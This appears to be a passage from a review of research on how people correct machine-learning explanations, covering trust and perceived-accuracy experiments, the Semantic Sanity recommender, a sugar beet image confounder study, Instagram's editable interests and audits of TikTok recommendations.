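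The promise of an update made no significant difference to any measure. Most participants who received the promise seem to have believed it at least mildly, since they gave an average rating of 4.71 out of 7 to the statement that the system correctly used their feedback. The only significant effect of correcting boxes was that people were more likely to think the program had got worse over the three rounds (F(1,103) = 3.95, p < 0.05). The difference in perceived accuracy fell just short of significance, and trust did not differ significantly.

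The paper's abstract goes further and reports that feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. The 2020 experiment supports that statement, but the new analysis does not. The follow-up had 107 people instead of 153 and may have been too small to detect the effect. If the true effect on trust were as large as in 2020, a sample of this size would detect it only about two times in three.

The researchers also reused some data. They kept the 2020 results for people who only judged pictures without an update and for people who corrected boxes with one, and recruited new participants for the other two combinations. Each type of feedback and each version of the instructions has one old group and one new group, so a general difference between the two periods would cancel out of both comparisons. It would appear as an interaction between feedback type and instructions, and the researchers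 found none.

All groups thought accuracy had declined by the third round, although it had not. Repeatedly seeing obvious mistakes seems to lower people's opinion of a program even when they do not help correct it.

### Correcting words instead of boxes

A box around a face has one right position, but Honeycutt and colleagues thought that people might react differently to corrections that involve more personal judgement, because they would feel that they were shaping the model instead of repairing it. Explanations might also help by themselves. Honeycutt and colleagues cite *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, by Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), as evidence that explanations help data labelers trust a program and give it suitable feedback. But Ghai and colleagues warn that explaining a model while it is still learning raises many open questions, because the explanations may affect the people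 who are teaching it.

The second and third experiments of the 2026 follow-up used a real naive Bayes classifier that classified textbook passages as history or computer science. It displayed the five words that contributed most to each decision. The researchers had reversed the weights of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so the model counted them as evidence for history. When one of these words appeared in the list, the explanation accurately showed that the model had used a wrong reason.

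One group gave the model no feedback. A second corrected its predictions and rated the relevance of its words, and a third could also replace and reorder the words. The researchers told the last two groups that the model would update between rounds of 15 passages, but it never did, and its accuracy was 80% in every round. The table compares all three experiments.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
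|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 online workers | 144 online workers | 94 computing students |
| What people could correct | Face boxes | Labels and top words | Labels and top words |
| Effect of the type of feedback on trust | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Effect on perceived accuracy | Just short of significance | Not significant | Not significant |
| Perceived accuracy over the rounds | Fell | Rose | Rose |

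In the text experiments, people who corrected words trusted the model about as much as people who gave no feedback. Those who made corrections had told the program which words mattered and waited for an update, but the model had not changed. This result counts against the idea that corrections without effect quickly destroy trust.

The participants may not have noticed, because each round contained new passages and they could not check whether the model's prediction for an old one had changed. A person who had removed "hardware" might have seen it again in a later list, but only if a later passage contained the word. Three rounds also left participants little time to become suspicious. The researchers did not ask them whether they felt in control, and trust is only an indirect sign of that.

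Participants in all groups believed that the model had become more accurate. Experiment 3 repeated Experiment 2 with the three sets of passages in every possible order. Perceived accuracy still rose, but by the researchers' measure the rise explained only 4.5% of the variation, compared with 16.6% in Experiment 2. The fixed order may therefore have caused part of the effect in Experiment 2, though the participants were also different. By the last round of Experiment 3, participants also rated the model's words as more relevant.

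Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that participants' idea of how to do the task shifted toward the model's method. This could be reasonable if the model used valid information that they lacked, but the researchers had deliberately given it three bad reasons. A user who gradually accepts whatever reasons a program displays will correct fewer of its real faults. The same habit might also reduce mistaken corrections, because people would stop correcting features that the model did not use. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

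The evidence that subjectivity makes the difference is suggestive at best. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they never varied subjectivity within one experiment. The face and text experiments also differed in the number of items, the comparison group and the amount of explanation. A box around a face is closer to being the program's answer than a reason for it, whereas a list of words gives at least some idea of how the program decided. The text task was not wholly subjective either, since every passage had a correct label.

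Other research makes the hypothesis plausible. Honeycutt and colleagues cite work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found that even a small amount of control makes people more willing to use an imperfect algorithm. They also describe a citation-suggestion program whose users rated the same suggestions as more relevant if they could adjust the program. A pleasant sense of control may therefore be a poor indicator of the quality of the result.

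### Errors that come early or late

The order in which people see a model succeed and fail can also influence them. In a 2021 experiment by Nourani, Roy and colleagues, as Pesenti and colleagues describe it, people who first saw a program do well relied on it too much and made more mistakes of their own. People who first saw it fail underestimated it. If the same effect occurred when users correct a model, those who saw sound explanations first might accept bad ones later.

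Pesenti and colleagues ran two experiments with a total of 713 people. Each picture contained one heavily blurred face and a box that supposedly showed which part of the picture the model had used. There was no actual model, as in the face-detection experiments by Honeycutt and colleagues. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. Wrong boxes either missed the face entirely or covered a quarter of the correct area.

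In the first experiment, 359 people each saw 40 pictures, 60% of them with a correct box. For one group the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed at 60%. The researchers measured feedback quality as the share of the correct area that the participant's final box covered.

| | Accuracy rises | Accuracy constant | Accuracy falls |
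|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Overlap with wrong boxes, easy pictures | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Overlap with wrong boxes, difficult pictures | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Trust and perceived accuracy (1 to 7) | 3.06 | 3.11 | 3.13 |

The order of the errors had no visible effect on the overall quality of the feedback or on the questionnaire answers. But on difficult pictures with wrong boxes, people who saw most of the errors early stayed further from the model's suggestion, by about 5% of the area of the box. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a small primacy effect, in which early information weighs more than later information.

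The second experiment had 354 participants and two sessions of 40 pictures. Between sessions, participants were told, falsely, that the model had been updated. In the first session, 40%, 60% or 80% of the boxes were correct, depending on the group, and the second session was identical for everyone. The quality of feedback in the second session averaged 0.78 in all three groups, and neither agreement with the model nor trust differed significantly. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. This agrees with the 2020 face experiment, where the direction of change between rounds did not affect trust.

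Pesenti and colleagues offer two reasons why the 2021 experiment found stronger effects. Its participants chose which cases to inspect, and they could not correct the program's output. Neither condition is typical of explanatory interactive learning. A person who has to place a box on every picture must look at each one, so first impressions may have less influence on the answer. But Pesenti and colleagues did not vary either condition to test these reasons.

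Wrong boxes may also have drawn people away from the right answer. In the first experiment, half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the correct area and half covered none of it, so someone who corrected every one perfectly would have an average overlap of 0.125 with the wrong boxes. Participants came close to this on easy pictures, at 0.14, but their overlap on difficult ones was 0.22. In the second session of the second experiment, perfect corrections would have given 0.19, and participants averaged 0.31. They may have accepted some wrong boxes or moved others too little, although a poor guess could also land partly on the wrong box by chance.

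The results suggest that people correct a bad explanation better when they can see what is wrong with it. Even when the face was blurred, participants knew that the box belonged on it, and the picture contained the information they needed. A doctor looking at a plausible heat map has a harder task, with no such evidence about the network.

The boxes in these experiments cannot be faithful or unfaithful, because there is no model behind them whose reasons they could show correctly or incorrectly. A misplaced box might represent a model that relies on the wrong region, or an explanation method that marks the wrong region when the model relies on the right one. Participants would have responded the same way to both, but in a real system their corrections would have had different effects.

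### An experiment on faithfulness

A suitable experiment could use the textbook task with a model that actually updates. Two groups would see the same predictions and the same list of words, in which "hardware" appears as evidence for history. One group's model would use the word that way, while the other's would ignore it, so the explanation would show a flaw that the second model doesn't have. The researchers would choose opening passages on which both models gave the same answers.

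Before the first correction, the groups would have the same information and should behave alike. Removing "hardware" would improve the first model and leave the second unchanged. Any later difference in people's trust, the number of corrections they made or their belief that the corrections worked would come from how the model responded. Showing people some of the same passages again after each update would give them a fair chance to notice whether the model had changed.

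To test the effect of omissions, the researchers could give both groups the model that misuses "hardware" and leave the word out of one group's lists. They could then count how many people in that group found the fault from the model's mistakes alone, and compare the accuracy of the two groups' corrected models.

If an explanation's faithfulness affected trust as strongly as making corrections did in the 2020 face experiment, a study of about 150 people split into two equal groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

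## Corrections in a working recommender and in plant science

Unlike the programs in the face and textbook experiments, the website Semantic Sanity learns from its users' corrections. It recommends recent computer science papers, and each user trains a personal feed by rating papers. In November 2019, five months after the launch, the developers let users rate topics as well. *LIMEADE* (Lee, Downey and colleagues, 2020) describes how the site turns an opinion about a word into training data for a model that does not work with words.

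### How Semantic Sanity uses a correction

The recommender represents each paper as an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the title and abstract. A support vector machine learns from the user's ratings which embeddings to recommend. The numbers in an embedding mean nothing to a reader, so the site needs a second model to explain its choices. This is a linear model of 20,000 common words and two-word phrases, trained to imitate the recommender:

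$$g(x') = w_0+\sum_i w_i x'_i .$$

Here $x'_i$ is high if term $i$ is frequent in the paper and rare in others, $w_i$ is the term's weight, and $w_i x'_i$ is its contribution to the score. Under each paper, the site displays four terms with high contributions, each with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Lee and colleagues first tried LIME, but fitting a new model for every paper on the page took too long. They instead fitted one linear model per feed, which is faster but may describe individual papers less accurately.

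Suppose a user clicks thumbs-up on "fairness":

1. The program finds the 100 papers in which the term is most prominent.
2. It averages their embeddings into one artificial training example.
3. It labels the example as liked (or as disliked, after a thumbs-down) and adds it to the user's ratings.
4. It retrains the recommender.

Users of the recommender ask for more or less of a topic, whereas CAIPI users state that a feature should not count. This difference makes false alarms less harmful. If the site displays "fairness" for a paper it recommended for other reasons, a thumbs-down still expresses a real preference that the recommender can learn from. As in CAIPI, though, users cannot respond to a term that the explanation omits.

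The site also makes its explanations less faithful on purpose. If it always displayed the terms with the highest contributions, a thumbs-up on "fairness" would bring more papers about fairness, all explained by the word "fairness", and the user would soon have nothing new to rate. Lee and colleagues call this the explanation-action tradeoff. The site therefore draws terms at random, with a probability proportional to the fourth power of the contribution. A term that contributes 0.4 is 16 times as likely to appear as one that contributes 0.2, but only about three times as likely as one that contributes 0.3, so a user may see a weaker reason instead of a stronger one. In the records of 300 users' feeds, the random draw kept the number of different terms roughly constant as users rated more topics, whereas a strict ranking would have reduced it.

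Users may not need this compromise if they have another way to steer the feed. In *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, Radensky, Downey and colleagues tested a version of the site that could also list the 80 most important terms for the whole feed. People who had this list wanted less variety in the explanations of individual papers, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A site could therefore put the controls in the list and keep the explanations of individual papers as faithful as possible.

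### More control without a better feed

Lee and colleagues asked 21 people to choose a subject and build a feed on it twice, once with only paper ratings and once with explanations and topic ratings as well. Both versions started from the same three papers, and participants had up to ten minutes for each. The table shows how many preferred each version.

| Which version... | Paper ratings only | Explanations and topic ratings |
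|---|---|---|
| do you trust more? | 4 | 17 |
| gives you more control? | 0 | 21 |
| is more transparent? | 3 | 18 |
| makes you more confident of not missing relevant papers? | 3 | 18 |
| is more intuitive? | 12 | 9 |

All the differences except the last were significant. Participants then rated the top 20 recommendations from each feed, all papers they had not seen on the site, without knowing which feed had produced them. The feed built from paper ratings alone scored slightly higher on both measures of quality, but neither difference was significant. Participants had given about the same number of ratings with each version, so topic ratings had no measurable advantage over the same number of paper ratings. With 21 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in either direction.

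A stronger sense of control can therefore come without a measurable benefit. In the laboratory experiments, some people credited their corrections with improvements that the researchers had scripted. The participants here did not make that mistake, because their topic ratings did change the recommender. One participant valued being able to separate the topics they liked from those they didn't within the same paper, which is real control even if the ranking does not improve. The risk of over-trust appears in the fourth row of the table, where 18 people felt more confident about the content of a feed that they did not favour when rating blind.

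The study does not show whether the faithfulness of the explanations mattered, because Lee and colleagues did not vary how approximate the terms were. Nobody saw the terms without the buttons, so the study cannot separate the effect of explanations from the effect of being able to respond to them. One participant would have found the terms "really really annoying" without the buttons, which fits the frustration that Smith-Renner and colleagues measured. People who trusted the full version more had made an average of 5.4 more topic ratings than those who trusted it less, which Lee and colleagues take as a sign that the buttons contributed to trust. But only four people trusted it less, and people who like a system for any reason may use it more.

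A simulation based on the site's records gave a somewhat better result. It used 30 feeds with 1,636 rated papers and an average of 4.4 rated terms per feed. Lee and colleagues trained recommenders on a few of the rated papers, with or without the term ratings, and tested how well they ranked the rest. The score in the table, NDCG, is 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Rated papers used in training | Papers only | Papers and terms |
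|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.884 | 0.899 |
| 5 | 0.901 | 0.910 |
| 10 | 0.908 | 0.913 |

The improvement was significant for the three rows together but not for any single row. Rating two papers plus the terms worked about as well as rating five papers, and rating five papers plus the terms worked about as well as rating ten. The 4.4 term ratings replaced three to five paper ratings, so they saved the user little or no effort. The simulation was also biased towards the terms, because it used every term rating in a feed, including those prompted by papers outside the training set.

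Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated corrections to 20 image classifiers. When the classifiers started with two training pictures, advice about regions of a picture raised accuracy by 9.3 percentage points, and extra labels raised it by 8.2. When they started with ten, the gains were 0.6 points from advice about regions and 0.9 from extra labels.

### Sugar beet leaves on agar

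Schramowski and colleagues used explanations to find a confounder that nobody had deliberately added to the data. They cut small discs from healthy sugar beet leaves and from leaves infected with a fungus, placed them on agar (a nutrient gel) and photographed them daily for five days. Of the 2,410 images, 1,906 showed infected leaves, and only about half of those had visible spots. A hyperspectral camera recorded wavelengths from 380 to 1,010 nanometres, a range that extends beyond visible light. A neural network trained on these images reached a balanced accuracy of 99% (the average of its accuracy on the two classes).

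The researchers found this result suspiciously good for such a difficult task. Grad-CAM maps showed the network focusing on the leaf in healthy samples but on the agar in infected ones, even when the leaf had visible spots. The researchers then found that the light reflected by the agar differed between healthy and infected samples. This supports the heat maps because it shows that the network could have used the agar to identify infected samples, but it doesn't show that the network did so.

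A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers used this one judgement to make a mask for every picture, then retrained the network with a right-reasons loss applied to Grad-CAM. Because the biologist did not correct the heat maps one by one, a misleading map of a single leaf could not have produced a wrong mask. The procedure is therefore safer than the usual correction loop, but it provides less evidence about how experts respond to misleading explanations.

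After the correction, the maps highlighted only the leaf, and in infected samples often just the spots. This is weak evidence that the network had changed, because the researchers had used Grad-CAM to train it and chosen the penalty's strength by looking at the maps.

Their other check did not depend on any explanation method. They had no test pictures without the confounder, so they replaced everything except the leaf with a uniform background. One version used the average of the training backgrounds, and the other used the average of the whole training pictures.

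| Test pictures | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average of whole pictures | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did better on both sets of altered pictures, which suggests that the correction changed the model and not just its heat maps. But the uncorrected network's 81% is surprisingly high if it relied on the agar to recognise infected leaves. A uniform background carries no information about the disease, so the network must also have been able to use the leaf. The heat maps may have exaggerated its dependence on the agar.

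The shortcut may not explain the whole fall to 50%, which is no better than guessing, because the altered background was also unfamiliar. The researchers trained another network only on pictures with replaced backgrounds, so that it could not learn anything from the agar. It scored 86% on such pictures but only 56% on the originals. An unfamiliar background can therefore lower a network's score by 30 percentage points even if the network has never learned the shortcut.

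On ordinary colour images, the network still used the background in some cases after the correction, although the researchers tried penalty strengths from 0.1 to 1,000. Accuracy changed little, from 89% to 87%. The researchers point out that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, which colour images do not contain. A user who saw the background still highlighted might blame the program for ignoring the correction, when the problem was that the images offered too little other evidence.

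Schramowski and colleagues state that their approach assumes faithful explanations. Their survey on trust shows why this assumption matters to users. It expanded a questionnaire that Teso and Kersting gave to 17 students. The 106 participants watched a program classify 30 tiny pictures as its accuracy rose from 50% to 100%. Each participant saw only one of three versions: no explanations, explanations that settled on the correct two pixels, or explanations that settled on a wrong pair.

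Final trust was significantly lower among people who saw the wrong pair than in the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. As accuracy rose, those two groups became more convinced that the program had learned the correct rule, but the group that saw the wrong pair did not. Schramowski and colleagues conclude that people do not forgive wrong explanations even when the predictions are correct. As with the 17 students, this distrust is justified only if the explanations were faithful, and the participants had no opportunity to correct them.

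### Editing interests on Instagram

In December 2025, Instagram began showing users a list of their inferred interests, which they can edit by removing topics or typing in new ones. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes the list as a summary of the topics that influence a user's recommendations. The feature had reached all of the app's main feeds by June 2026. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Instagram's owner Meta, explains how the feature works and gives results.

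A language model proposes interests based on the user's recent activity. The program discards those with fewer than three supporting events and displays a selection of the rest. When 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests, they called about 88.5% accurate. This figure measures how well the list describes the users, not how faithfully it describes the recommender, because an interest can be true of a person and have no influence on what they see. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% reflected videos they had watched without being interested in the topic. If the recommender uses such an interest, displaying it is faithful, and the user has found a mistake in the recommender's reasons to correct.

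Guo and colleagues do not rely on retraining to apply users' edits. When a user adds "Painting", separate parts of the system search for matching videos, rank them higher and reserve a few of the top places for them. An edit can therefore work even if the list describes the recommender inaccurately. On average, users received a matching video on the same day for 79.6% of the interests they had just added. In a randomised test, removing these parts of the system lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. About 46% of added interests might therefore have produced a same-day match without them, although the two figures use slightly different definitions. A user who adds an interest and soon sees a matching video will probably credit the edit, but in more than half of these cases the video might have appeared without it.

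It is less clear that people liked the result. They gave a "like" to 11.6% of the videos that matched their added interests and to 9.9% of other recommendations, but skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. These comparisons were not randomised, so the type of video may explain some of the differences.

### What outsiders and operators can test

Outsiders can prove that an explanation in a live system is false if it refers to something on record. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an earlier audit of the reasons TikTok gives for recommending a video. Many were very generic, such as the video being popular in the user's country, and others cited actions that had never taken place, such as commenting on a similar video. A feature attribution is harder to check because it refers to the model's internal workings. Semantic Sanity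 records that a user saw the term "fairness", but not whether the topic affected the recommendation. To find out, the operator could delete the word from the recommended paper's abstract, compute a new embedding and see whether the score changes.

Outsiders can also test whether corrections work. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied the histories of TikTok accounts so that several accounts started from the same state, then made them react differently to videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. Marking videos as "Not Interested" made the topic appear less often, usually more so than skipping them did. When the accounts went back to watching such videos, the topic often dominated the feed again. TikTok may have been responding to the new viewing, but a user might think it had ignored the earlier corrections.

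Usage records do not show users' reasons. People who stop correcting a model may be satisfied, may have run out of new terms to rate, or may have decided that their corrections have no effect. Semantic Sanity's users rated 21,713 papers but only 1,320 topics, partly because the topic buttons were added later. The totals do not show whether poor explanations also discouraged people from rating topics.

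An operator could test this by randomly assigning users to different explanations of the same recommender. On Semantic Sanity, one group could see the highest-contributing terms and another the current random draw. Because the random draw also makes the terms more varied, a third group could see equally varied terms chosen regardless of contribution. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether less faithful explanations change how much people correct, how much they trust the site and how good their feeds become.
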